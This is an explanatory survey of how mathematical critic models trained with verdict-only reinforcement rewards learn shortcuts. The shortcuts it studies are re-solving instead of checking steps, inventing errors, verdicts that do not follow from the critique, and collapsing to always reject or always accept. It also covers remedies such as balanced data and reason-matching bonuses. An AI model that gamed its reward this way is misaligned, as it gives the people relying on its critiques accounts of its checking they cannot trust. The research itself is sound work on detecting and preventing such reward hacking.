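# Shortcuts learned by mathematical critic models trained on outcome-based rewards

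## What a step-level critic is and how it is trained

In research on mathematical reasoning, a critic is a language model that comments on the steps of a worked solution and then judges whether the solution is right. The comments are called the critique, the judgment is called the verdict, and the model that wrote the solution is called the solver. A critic is also called a "verifier" or "judge" in research papers. A step-level critic works through the solution one step at a time and usually ends by naming the first wrong step.

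In 2025 and 2026, several research groups trained critics by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the critic's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score often depends on the verdict alone, because a program can compare a verdict with a known label much more easily than it can judge whether written criticism is sound. The critic can therefore learn shortcuts, which are ways of reaching the right verdict without checking the solution.

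The quality of the critique matters because people use critics to find faults they would otherwise miss. The idea goes back to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh et al., 2022), which found that people found about 50% more flaws in summaries with the help of model-written critiques. If a critic only labelled a two-page solution "incorrect", the reader would still have to find the error, and so would a solver that has to revise its work. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen et al., 2025) therefore asks a critic for computer code both to judge whether a solution is correct and to make suggestions the solver can act on.

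### An example solution and a good critique

Suppose a solver receives the equation 3(x − 2) = x + 8 and writes four steps:

1. Expand the bracket: 3x − 6 = x + 8.
2. Collect the terms in x on the left and the numbers on the right: 2x = 2.
3. Divide both sides by 2: x = 1.
4. The answer is x = 1.

The right answer is 7. The mistake is in step 2, where the solver subtracted 6 from 8 instead of adding it. The division in step 3 is correct, but the equation is wrong.

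A good critique might run as follows:

> Step 1 is correct because 3 times x is 3x and 3 times −2 is −6. In step 2, subtracting x from both sides leaves 2x − 6 = 8, and adding 6 to both sides then gives 2x = 14. The solution has 2x = 2, which is what subtracting 6 from 8 would give. The first wrong step is therefore step 2.

This critique redoes the operation described in step 2, shows where the result differs and explains the probable cause of the slip. The verdict follows from the critique, and none of it requires knowing the final answer. A poor critique would repeat that the solver has collected the terms and call the step correct. *DeepCritic* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a small general-purpose model approving a false claim about divisibility this way. It also helps to test a doubtful claim with a number. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reproduces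 a critique of a solution that relies on cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The critic substitutes 30°, finds that the two sides have opposite signs, and marks the step as wrong.

Critics differ in how much they read at once and in the form of their verdict. The critic in *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reads a whole solution and ends with "right" or "wrong". *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) scores proofs 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0.5 means the overall logic is sound but there are minor errors or omitted details. The critic in *STEPWISER* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reads the problem, the steps so far and one new step, and judges only the new step. Researchers also have to choose how to divide a solution into steps. Many cut it at every blank line, which can separate a sentence from the equation it introduces.

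### Where the labels come from

The training program rewards a verdict by comparing it with a label. The easiest kind to produce is the outcome label, which depends only on whether the solution's final answer matches the known answer, so no person has to read the solution. The example ends in 1 and the known answer is 7, so its outcome label is "incorrect". But a solution whose second mistake cancels its first gets the label "correct". Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that automatic grading goes wrong in such cases, which are common on hard problems. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions that reached the right final answer. The experts found a wrong step in 3.5% of those from GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and in 51.8% of those from Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

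Step labels avoid this problem but are expensive to collect. Lightman and colleagues paid people to mark each step positive, negative or neutral, where neutral covers steps that are technically valid but misleading or unhelpful. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The labels used for training stop at the first wrong step, partly to limit cost and partly because, according to Zheng and colleagues, "correct" loses its clear meaning after a mistake. Step 3 of the example is valid algebra but part of a wrong solution, so two careful readers could label it differently.

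The third kind of label is also a step label, but it is estimated instead of assigned by a human reader. A model finishes the solution many times from a given point, and the share of these completions, called rollouts, that reach the known answer estimates how promising that point is. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced this method for training models that score mathematical steps, using eight rollouts per step.

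This calculation for step 2 of the example uses 16 rollouts per step, the number Xiong and colleagues used, and invented counts of correct completions. The solver finishes the solution 16 times from the end of step 1, and 12 of the completions reach x = 7. It then finishes the solution 16 times from the end of step 2, and only 2 reach 7, because in those two the solver went back and corrected the slip. The share correct is 12/16 = 0.75 before step 2 and 2/16 = 0.125 after it.

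A rule turns these shares into a label, and the choice of rule can reverse the label. Under the simplest rule in *Math-Shepherd*, a step is good if any rollout from it succeeds. Two did, so step 2 passes. Xiong and colleagues also tried a rule based on the ratio of the two shares. Here the ratio is 0.125/0.75, or about 0.17, which is far below their reported threshold of 0.8, so step 2 fails, as it should. They object that the simpler rule treats a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% like one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. The ratio rule would also pass both steps, since 55/60 is about 0.92. That seems reasonable, because with 16 rollouts a drop of five percentage points is less than one completion.

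*DeepCritic* uses a stricter rule to find the first wrong step. All rollouts from that step and every later step must fail, and more than half of the rollouts from each earlier step must succeed. If no step meets both conditions, *DeepCritic* excludes the solution from the training data, as it would the example with the counts above.

Rollout labels need no human annotators, but generating them takes time and compute. Labelling the steps for 40,000 problems took Xiong and colleagues about 14 days on eight A100 graphics processors with their larger model. The labels also depend on which model writes the completions, because a strong solver recovers from mistakes that a weak one would not. Zheng and colleagues add that the method has the same weakness as outcome labels, since a rollout can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. *Math-Shepherd* acknowledges that its definition of a good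 step introduces some noise.

### Reinforcement learning with a verdict-only reward

Critics are often trained by imitation before reinforcement learning. This teaches a model to write critiques in a form that a program can read. Yang, Wang and colleagues, for instance, collected 1,885 critiques from GPT-5 and trained their models on the 1,339 that had the right format and verdict.

The simplest critic reads a solution and writes a critique that ends with a verdict. A program extracts the verdict and compares it with the label, ignoring the rest of the critique. In the experiments of Yang, Wang and colleagues, the reward is 0.7 for a match and 0 for anything else. Xiong and colleagues use 1 and 0. Both are verdict-only rewards. Yang, Wang and colleagues use one because the intermediate steps of a critique are hard to verify. They note that a critique with faulty reasoning therefore receives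 the same reward as a sound one if its verdict happens to be correct.

The program must then turn rewards into changes to the model. The usual method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training solvers. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model of similar size to predict the reward that an output should expect. GRPO does without the second model and compares outputs with one another:

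1. Sample a group of outputs for the same prompt.
2. Score each output.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score.
4. Divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread.

The advantage of output i is (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r), where r stands for the scores of the whole group. Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others, while limiting how far one update can move the model.

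Suppose three of four critiques of the example solution end in "incorrect" and earn a reward of 1, and the fourth ends in "correct" and earns 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each of the three gets an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.43, or about 0.58, and the fourth gets about −1.73.

GRPO in this form gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output. Suppose one of the three successful critiques found the slip in step 2, while another marked the correct expansion in step 1 as an error. Training reinforces both critiques equally, including the sentence that wrongly faults step 1. If all four critiques had reached the same verdict, every advantage would be zero and the critic would learn nothing from the solution in that round.

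### Measuring a critic

Researchers often split a critic's accuracy into two figures, because a single figure can hide which kind of mistake the critic makes. Acceptance accuracy, which Yang, Wang and colleagues write as P1, is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts. Rejection accuracy, P2, is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Suppose a critic sees 100 solutions of each kind, accepts 95 of the correct ones and rejects 30 of the incorrect ones. Its overall accuracy is 62.5%, but P1 = 0.95 and P2 = 0.30 show that it accepts most incorrect solutions.

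ProcessBench, which a team at Alibaba released in December 2024, is a common test for step-level critics. It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve solvers to problems from four public collections, ranging from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad problems. The critic must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Numbering starts at 0, so the right output for the example solution is 1. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics labeled the solutions. At least three had to agree on each solution, and the team discarded about 30% of the solutions because too few agreed.

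The score is the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), of accuracy on faulty solutions and accuracy on fault-free ones, so it stays low if either is low. Accuracy on faulty solutions is a stricter measure than P2 because the critic has to identify the right step, not just reject the solution. Zheng and colleagues call the score F1, though it differs from the usual statistic of that name. They chose it to balance excessive criticism against missed errors. In their 2024 results, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a general model with no special training as a critic, was right on 99.1% of the fault-free OlympiadBench solutions but only 2.1% of the faulty ones. A simple average would give it 50.6, while the harmonic mean gives it 4.1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had the opposite imbalance on the MATH problems, with 2.7% on fault-free solutions and 41.9% on faulty ones, for a score of 5.1.

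Later papers sometimes misdescribe the two classes. Xiong and colleagues, for example, write that the score combines accuracy on problems with correct final answers and accuracy on those with incorrect ones. ProcessBench instead counts a solution as faulty if annotators found a wrong step in it. Half of the 3,400 solutions reach the right final answer, but annotators found a wrong step in 521 of these 1,700. Those 521 make up nearly a quarter of the 2,221 faulty solutions, and a critic that only compares final answers would pass all of them.

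### Four shortcuts

In re-solving, the critic solves the equation itself, gets 7, sees that the solution ends in 1, and rejects it without checking step 2. A one-sided critic gives almost every solution the same verdict, whatever the steps contain. An invented error is one that the critic reports but the solution does not contain. Shao, Luo and colleagues point out that a critic can report such errors in a flawed proof, give the proof the right score and still receive the full reward. An unsupported verdict does not follow from the critique before it, as when a critic approves all four steps of the example and then declares the solution incorrect.

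## Working out what a verdict-only reward pays for

We can predict some shortcuts before training starts by calculating the average reward a critic would earn if it checked nothing, then comparing that with what careful checking would earn. If the two are close, training will do little to encourage checking.

### What a guess earns

The simplest critic of this kind flips a coin. If the only possible verdicts are "correct" and "incorrect", it is right half the time. Yang, Wang and colleagues give a reward of 0.7 for a right verdict, so this critic would average 0.35 per critique.

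Guessing earns less reward when the critic has to say where the error is. Suppose a solution has nine steps and the critic must either name the first wrong one or answer "none". There are ten possible answers, so a critic that picks at random is right one time in ten. A critic that always answered "none" would do better wherever error-free solutions are common, and one that solved the problem again could often tell whether "none" was correct before guessing.

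A solver can be wrong in far more ways than a critic, which answers a true/false question every time it labels a solution "correct" or "incorrect". Someone who mishandles 3(x − 2) = x + 8 could end up with almost any number, and few mistakes lead to the correct answer, 7. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* that this is why rewarding the final outcome works well for solving mathematics and badly for judging. They note that people who train solvers often remove multiple-choice and true/false problems, which are too easy to guess, or rewrite them as fill-in-the-blank questions.

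The contrast is weaker on hard problems. In ProcessBench, about half of the right answers to Omni-MATH problems came from solutions with a wrong step. A large answer space makes lucky guesses rare, but a solver can still reach the right answer through an argument with a gap.

A larger answer space also leaves more groups with no training signal, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group. If a critic guesses among ten answers, all eight critiques in a group will be wrong 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the critic will then learn nothing from that solution. With coin-flip verdicts, all eight critiques earn the same reward in less than 1% of groups.

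*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) deals with this problem in critics that label each step of an AI agent's work. When the agent has failed, the critic's step score is the product of two numbers, one for leaving correct steps alone and one for catching wrong steps. A critic that gives every step the same label scores zero, but so does every critique in a group if none of them catches a real mistake. The full reward therefore gives the step score a weight of 0.7 and adds 0.3 for the right overall verdict, so that the critic has something to learn from early in training. This also rewards some guessing, because a critic that marked every step of a failed run as wrong would still get the 0.3.

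### Eight critiques of one solution

Average rewards show how well guessing scores. We can see what training reinforces by looking at a single GRPO group. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of the faulty solution to 3(x − 2) = x + 8. Four identify the real error in step 2. Two reject the solution for an invented error in step 1, where the solver expanded the bracket correctly. The last two accept it.

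With a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, six critiques get 1 and two get 0. The proportion is the same as in the earlier group of four, so the advantages are also the same. The table compares them with the advantages from a reward for naming the first wrong step, where the rewards have an average and a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Critique | Number | Advantage when the verdict is correct/incorrect | Advantage when the verdict is the first wrong step |
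|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the slip in step 2 | 4 | +0.58 | +1 |
| Invents an error in step 1 | 2 | +0.58 | −1 |
| Accepts the solution | 2 | −1.73 | −1 |

Under the correct/incorrect reward, all six rejections get the same advantage, so a third of the group's positive advantage goes to critiques that are wrong about the mathematics. Asking the critic which step is wrong fixes this case, but only because the invented error is in a different step from the real one. A critique that named step 2 and claimed that 3x − x is not 2x would still earn the full reward. Catching that error requires checking the critique's claims, for example with a meta-verifier, a model that checks whether the reported faults exist.

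The effect of many updates may depend on the critic's starting habits. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO in which different ways of answering compete for probability. The model predicts that, among ways of answering that earn the same reward, the one with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. In the example, real findings outnumber invented errors by two to one, so real findings would take over. If a weak critic began by inventing errors more often than it found real ones, invented errors would take over instead. The mathematical model is simplified, since an update to a real language model also changes the probability of related outputs.

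### How often a right verdict comes with a bad critique

Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often outcome and reasoning disagree when models solve problems and when they judge responses. For solving, they used MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each model's solution with a reference solution and assessed both the answer and the reasoning. For judging, they used HelpSteer3, which records human preferences between pairs of responses to general, scientific, coding and multilingual requests. The critic wrote a critique of both responses and picked the one it judged better. A program checked this choice against the human preference, and Gemini 2.5 Pro measured how similar the critique was to one written by a person.

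They describe the probability of a mismatch in mathematics as "extremely low" for every model, but mismatches were common in judging. A flawed critique accompanied 26.10% of the correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.62% of those by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44.24% of those by RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-Qwen-7B, a small model that specializes in judging. In one of their examples, a critic picks the better of two answers about the French Revolution but says both are factually correct. The human reviewer preferred the same answer because the other contained historical inaccuracies.

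These percentages do not carry over directly to critics of mathematical steps. The judging task is preference comparison, where a critic can have a legitimate reason that the human reviewer did not mention, and the similarity measure may count that critique as flawed. The study also assessed solutions for validity but critiques for agreement with a person, and some of the gap between the two tasks may come from that difference. The similarity measure was fairly accurate in a small test. On 49 critiques that the researchers labeled by hand, Gemini gave the right label 45 times when it compared the core arguments, and 36 times when it was simply asked whether the critique was correct.

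A different measure gives quite different rates. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also used HelpSteer3, but they asked Gemini 3 Pro whether each critique captured the main reasons in a reference critique, which the same model had compiled from several human reviews. By this test, only 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices had an unsound critique, less than half the rate that Wang, Wang and colleagues found. The exact percentages therefore mean little on their own, but comparisons within one study are still useful. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, a specialized judging model, chose the preferred response about equally often (74.1% and 74.7%), but 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices had unsound critiques, compared with 59.0% of RRM-32B's.

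Those figures describe finished models, so they do not show whether verdict-only training caused the bad critiques. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested this more directly by training critics that differed only in their reward. They measured the average share of a human reviewer's reasons that each critic recovered. Verdict-only training lowered this share from 25.1% to 21.1%, while a reward that also required matching reasons raised it to 37.2%. The two critics earned almost identical verdict rewards during training, so a researcher who tracked only that reward would have missed the difference. Under verdict-only training, the proportion of the critic's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 17.76% to 61.97%.

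*R-Align* found a less consistent effect. After verdict-only training, the rate of unsound critiques on HelpSteer3 rose from 40.0% to 46.9% for a 14-billion-parameter model but fell from 45.8% to 44.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. On two other test sets, the rate rose for both models, though by only one or two percentage points for the smaller one. The two studies suggest that verdict-only training can make critiques worse while verdicts stay the same or improve, but the size of the effect varies widely. Neither study trained critics to find errors in mathematical steps.

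Wang, Wang and colleagues responded by adding a bonus to the reward. A correct verdict earns 1, plus the bonus if the critique is similar enough to the human one. A wrong verdict never earns the bonus. With a 7-billion-parameter critic, removing the bonus lowered verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 73.8% to 71.3%. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later used the same kind of mismatch measure to test a more detailed reward for critiques. The share of correct verdicts with unreliable critiques was 25.81% without that reward and 17.14% with it.

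The bonus is also worth checking for ways a critic could get it with little effort. Wang, Wang and colleagues first scored critiques by recall, the share of the human reviewer's points that the critique covered. The critic learned to list too many points, because extra ones didn't lower its score. They switched to a score that also penalizes unmatched points, but in long training runs the critic began repeating the same points. They then had to instruct the scoring model to check for repetition.

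### Why verdict-only rewards can still work

Despite these problems, critics often improve under verdict-only rewards. Yang, Wang and colleagues, who call such rewards "noised", cite three earlier studies that used them successfully on classification tasks. Their 7-billion-parameter critic averaged 73.8% accuracy on test sets where a coin flip would get 50%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.0%. Their main comparison gives solving accuracy before reinforcement learning, but not critique accuracy. Training on critiques alone raised the larger model's solving accuracy from 41.6% to 48.3%. The model evidently became better at mathematics, although practice at re-solving could produce the same gain.

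*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a similar result. In one experiment, a critic was rewarded only for correctly judging whether another model's solutions were right, and it learned to classify them reasonably well. The result doesn't show whether the critic's reasons also improved.

A critic can give good verdicts without writing good step checks, because it can base its verdict on the problem and the solution instead. Some researchers nevertheless expect good verdicts to come with good checks. *ScalePRM* (2025) treats the final verdict as an implicit summary of the checks, because the critic writes the verdict last and each word depends on the text before it. The checks can therefore influence the verdict, but they don't have to.

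*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues this more carefully. Its critic reasons about a solution, labels each step as valid or invalid and then judges the whole solution, but only the final judgment affects the reward. The paper argues that this reward favors faithful checking "when correct outcome prediction depends on tracking step validity". The disagreement is largely about how often that condition holds.

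Rad and colleagues modeled training with rewards that contain errors, using the quantity J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. Applied to critics, the true-positive rate is the chance that a sound critique earns the reward, and the false-positive rate is the chance that an unsound one does. Training moves toward sound critiques if J is positive and toward unsound ones if J is negative. If J is zero, training has no preferred direction.

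Suppose half of a critic's critiques are sound and always reach the right verdict, while the other half end in a blind guess. J is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for a correct/incorrect verdict and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for a verdict with ten possible answers. In the model, the average advantage of sound critiques over unsound ones is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. This advantage is about 1.15 for the correct/incorrect verdict and 1.81 for the ten-way verdict, so both rewards favor sound critiques, but the ten-way verdict does so more strongly.

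Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by corrupting the rewards of a model learning to write Python programs. Its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. In theory, as long as J is positive, errors only slow learning, but a real training run can end before the model catches up. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that at J = 0.3 the model finished with a score of 14.6 or 16.0, depending on the kind of error, compared with 20.8 when the rewards were accurate.

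The corrupted rewards in that experiment were random, so the model could not learn to cause the errors. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. They describe an experiment on arithmetic problems in which the reward wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". Accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the flaw. When a false reward came only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

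Coin-flipping resembles that unreliable false reward, so it is a poor strategy for a critic that can check solutions well, but it becomes more competitive on hard problems. If careful checking gives the right verdict only 60% of the time, J is 0.1 and checking earns barely more reward than guessing. Re-solving competes more strongly with checking on problems the critic can already solve. If the critic's own answer is always right and the label depends only on the final answer, re-solving earns the full reward every time. Perfect checking cannot earn more, so J is zero or below and the reward gives the critic no reason to check the steps.

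## Preventing critics from giving almost every solution the same verdict

A critic with no mathematical ability can earn more reward by always giving the same verdict than a critic that checks every solution. Suppose a training batch contains 80 wrong solutions and 20 correct ones, and a critic earns 1 for each correct verdict and 0 for each wrong one. A critic that rejects everything averages 0.80, while one that checks every solution and judges 75% of each kind correctly averages 0.75. Training on this batch therefore favors rejecting everything.

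If a critic is equally accurate on correct and incorrect solutions, it earns more reward by checking them than by always giving the more common verdict only if its accuracy exceeds the proportion of solutions for which that verdict is right. GRPO doesn't change this, because in 80 of the 100 groups it reinforces the critiques that reject the solution.

A milder bias can develop even in a critic that does check. Suppose it finds a feature that is twice as common in right solutions as in wrong ones. If half of all solutions are right, a solution with this feature has a two in three chance of being right, so the critic should accept it. If only one in ten is right, the chance falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%, and the critic should reject it. Rejecting is sensible for that training batch, but it becomes a fault when people use the critic on solutions from a stronger solver, where the same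 evidence should lead it to accept. The bias also damages the critiques, because a critic that rejects a right solution must either report an error that doesn't exist or give a verdict that its critique doesn't support.

### How the share of right solutions sets the direction

Yang, Wang and colleagues worked out how strongly an uneven batch pulls a critic toward one verdict. Let p be the share of right solutions in the training data. With their reward of 0.7 for a right verdict, a critic earns on average

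0.7[pP1 + (1 − p)P2]

where P1 is its acceptance accuracy and P2 its rejection accuracy. They assume that the two trade off against each other, so that their sum S stays roughly constant over a few updates. Replacing P2 with S − P1 gives

0.7[(2p − 1)P1 + (1 − p)S]

Only the first term depends on P1, so the average reward changes with P1 at the rate 0.7(2p − 1). If fewer than half of the solutions are right, this rate is negative, and the critic can raise its average reward by accepting fewer solutions.

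During the training of Qwen2.5-7B, p rose from about 0.1 early on to about 0.45 late in training, so the rate went from about −0.56 to about −0.07. A critic that gave up ten percentage points of P1 for ten points of P2 would have gained 0.056 in average reward early on, but only 0.007 near the end. The incentive to reject solutions is therefore eight times as strong at the start, when the critic has had the least practice at judging.

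The team's own results show that the sum P1 + P2 doesn't stay fixed for a whole run. They tested critics on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, where accuracy is (P1 + P2)/2. A critic trained on randomly chosen solutions scored 74.9%, while one trained on balanced data scored 78.6%, so the sums were about 1.50 and 1.57. Imbalance made the critic worse at telling right from wrong, which the derivation doesn't predict. With a fixed sum, an uneven training set would change which solutions the critic misjudged but not its accuracy on this test.

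The reward still pulls the critic in the same direction under the weaker assumption that each point gained in P2 lowers P1 by k points. The reward rises as long as k is less than (1 − p)/p. At p = 0.1 the limit is 9, so the reward rises even if the critic loses eight points of acceptance accuracy for each point of rejection accuracy it gains. At p = 0.45 the limit is about 1.2, so the reward rises only if the loss in P1 is at most slightly larger than the gain in P2. The derivation is therefore a strong explanation of early drift but a weak one of anything that happens late in training.

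### Weighting rewards or choosing solutions in pairs

Yang, Wang and colleagues had one model write several solutions to each problem and then several critiques of some of those solutions, and trained it on both. They compared three ways of handling the surplus of wrong solutions.

The simplest method was to sample solutions at random and leave the imbalance between right and wrong ones uncorrected. Another method kept the random sample but changed the rewards, giving 0.35/p for accepting a right solution and 0.35/(1 − p) for rejecting a wrong one, where p is the fraction of solutions that are right. At p = 0.1, these rewards are 3.5 and about 0.39, so each right solution counts nine times as much as a wrong one. If P1 is the probability of accepting a right solution and P2 the probability of rejecting a wrong one, the average reward is 0.35(P1 + P2). This doesn't depend on p, and it doesn't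 rise when the critic becomes less accurate on one kind of solution and equally more accurate on the other.

The remaining method was a filter that discarded a problem's solutions if they were all right or all wrong. Otherwise, it kept one right and one wrong solution, chosen at random. The filter also limited the number of critiques. Without it, critiques would have far outnumbered solutions in training, because n solutions with n critiques each make n² critiques.

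Critique accuracy averaged 74.9% with random sampling, 77.4% with weighted rewards and 78.6% with the filter. The order was the same on all five test sets, which makes a chance result less likely. Solving accuracy also rose, from 57.3% with random sampling to 59.3% with the filter. Filtering beat weighting by only 1.2 points in critique accuracy, and balance may not be the reason, because the filter also removes problems whose solutions are all right or all wrong.

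Another weakness of weighting is that it has no effect in the usual form of GRPO, where every critique in a group concerns the same solution. Every right verdict in the group earns the same amount, so a weight that makes that amount five times larger also makes the standard deviation five times larger, and the advantages stay the same. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe mixing solutions and critiques in the same group, where the weights do change the advantages because the critiques are compared with solutions that earn 1 or 0. A team that grouped critiques separately would need to apply the weights after calculating the advantages, or skip the division by the standard deviation.

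### When most of the labels are "correct"

Imbalance can also push a critic toward accepting everything. Xiong and colleagues trained a critic to judge one step at a time, and most of their labels were positive. This is natural for step labels, even if the solver is often wrong. For example, a nine-step solution that first goes wrong at step 7 would add one "incorrect" label to a training set of whole solutions but six "correct" labels to a training set of steps.

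The researchers began with solvers of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, which they had taught to divide their solutions into steps that each had a single purpose. For the larger model, this reduced the average solution from 9.9 steps to 6.8. The solver then wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only problems with both right and wrong answers among the 16. They used rollouts to label each step positive or negative, then reduced the larger class until the two were equal in number. During reinforcement learning, the critic wrote four critiques of each step.

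To measure the effect of balancing, they trained another 7-billion-parameter critic without it. Its average ProcessBench score was 47.9, compared with 60.5 for the balanced critic.

| Test set | Errors found, balanced | Errors found, unbalanced | Fault-free solutions accepted, balanced | Fault-free solutions accepted, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.5% | 42.5% | 80.0% | 95.5% |
| MATH | 62.6% | 41.6% | 72.6% | 80.2% |
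| OlympiadBench | 57.2% | 29.8% | 48.2% | 65.8% |
| Omni-MATH | 49.4% | 29.4% | 50.2% | 49.6% |

On GSM8K, the unbalanced critic accepted nearly every fault-free solution but missed more than half of the errors. A plain average of the scores on fault-free and faulty solutions greatly understates this problem. It falls only from 73.3 with the balanced critic to 69.0 with the unbalanced one, while the harmonic mean that ProcessBench uses falls from 72.6 to 58.8. The unbalanced critic would even have the higher overall accuracy on a test where more than about 61% of the solutions were fault-free. Across all four test sets, the plain average falls by 6.5 points and the harmonic mean by 12.6.

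These figures are further evidence against a fixed sum. On every test set, the unbalanced critic lost more in errors found than it gained in fault-free solutions accepted. On Omni-MATH, its rate of finding errors was 20 points lower, and it also accepted slightly fewer fault-free solutions. The comparison with P1 and P2 is inexact because finding the first wrong step is harder than rejecting a solution.

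Xiong and colleagues found the same pattern with the two other rules they used to turn rollouts into labels. Under every rule and on every test set, leaving out the balancing step lowered the share of errors found by between 20 and 29 points. The share of fault-free solutions accepted rose on every test set except Omni-MATH. The twelve comparisons are not independent, because they share the same problems and starting model, but the drop in errors found is large in all of them.

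The paper doesn't show how much imbalance caused the 12.6-point loss. It reports that 56.5% of labels were positive under the ratio rule, but that figure comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a threshold of 0.8. The balancing experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model, for which the chosen threshold was 0.7. A lower threshold passes at least as many steps when applied to the same rollouts, but the larger model produced different rollouts, and the paper doesn't report their share of positive labels, so we can't conclude that a 56.5% majority is enough to cause that loss.

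A small bias at each step could still have a large effect on whole solutions, because a step-level critic passes a solution only if it accepts every step. If a solution has six steps and the critic judges them independently, it must accept 96.3% of the steps in fault-free solutions to pass 80.0% of those solutions, and 99.2% to pass 95.5%. A change of about three percentage points in the step acceptance rate is therefore enough to produce the difference on GSM8K.

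The experiment also shows how the separate figures help diagnose a critic's weakness. Xiong and colleagues trained another 7-billion-parameter critic on balanced data but had it give its verdict without reasoning first. Its average score was also 47.9. It accepted 82.5% of fault-free GSM8K solutions, close to the full version's 80.0%, but found only 45.5% of errors. Balancing the data again would not have helped, because the critic was worse at detecting mistakes but accepted correct solutions about as readily.

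### Other critics with a fixed verdict

In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first trained a critic to imitate critiques that a small model had written with access to the reference solution. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on solutions of which about 75% were wrong, and it quickly shifted toward giving almost every solution the verdict "False". With that imbalance, a critic that rejects everything gets an average reward of about 0.75, so a critic that assesses each solution must be right more than three-quarters of the time to do better.

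They sampled right and wrong solutions in equal numbers, and the critic stopped giving almost every solution the same verdict. A plot of the critic's verdicts during training shows the collapse clearly, but not how much accuracy the critic lost. They also restricted training to problems that the solver got right less than 60% of the time. This was meant to focus the critic's training on right answers that most of the solver's attempts miss, since a critic that rejects those is of little use for choosing among several attempts.

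*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe collapse. The paper trains one model to solve problems, judge its solutions and revise the ones it rejects. No known answers are used, so the model's most frequent answer is treated as correct. When two earlier methods were combined in this setting for comparison, without balancing the verdicts, the critic's acceptance accuracy dropped to near zero and its rejection accuracy rose to almost 100%.

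Each rejection by the critic triggered a revision, so the model kept revising solutions that were already right, and its accuracy after revision fell from around 45% to nearly zero. Its accuracy on first attempts then collapsed too. According to Pan and colleagues, the collapse happened because wrong solutions tend to vary more than solutions that reach the most common answer, so the critic learns much more about what a wrong solution looks like.

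Their own method trains on equal numbers of critiques for each class and avoids the collapse. But it also uses GRPO, while the comparison used proximal policy optimization. Because the experiment changed both the balance and the algorithm, it supports balancing less directly than the experiment by Xiong and colleagues.

Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions also didn't make this critic equally good at recognizing both. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, it wrongly discarded only about 5% of right solutions but caught just under 50% of wrong ones, up from about 22%. One plausible reason is that the wrong solutions in its training set were much too easy to reject. They had the rarest answer in each group, while the critic's job was to catch wrong answers that most of the group shared.

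*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the opposite failure, which it calls "always-yes collapse". A model checks its own responses against a list of requirements, and its verdicts determine its reward for writing those responses. The model can end up approving nearly every response on every item. One cause is that the model may be overconfident when judging the responses it finds easiest to write. Another is that approving more responses raises the reward, just as writing better ones does. Neither cause depends on the proportion of good responses, so equalizing the numbers of good and bad responses would not prevent the collapse.

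Some critics strongly favor one verdict even before they are trained for the task. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* tested six large general-purpose models on records of AI agents' work. On 600 software-engineering runs, GPT-5.5 detected 82.0% of the failed runs, but only 60.9% of the runs it flagged had failed. The test included 306 failed and 294 successful runs, so GPT-5.5 must have accepted only about 45% of the successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted about 83% of the successful runs but caught just 31.7% of the failures. A researcher who measures only the finished critic could therefore mistake a bias the original model already had for an effect of the reward. Comparing P1 and P2 before and after training would separate the two.

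### When all the sampled verdicts agree

A critic can also get stuck on a verdict because it stops trying alternatives. Xiong and colleagues saw entropy, a measure of the variety in a model's outputs, fall quickly during training, especially in the 7-billion-parameter critic. All four critiques of a step then often reached the same verdict, so they received equal rewards and their advantages were zero. Progress stopped after about 200 updates.

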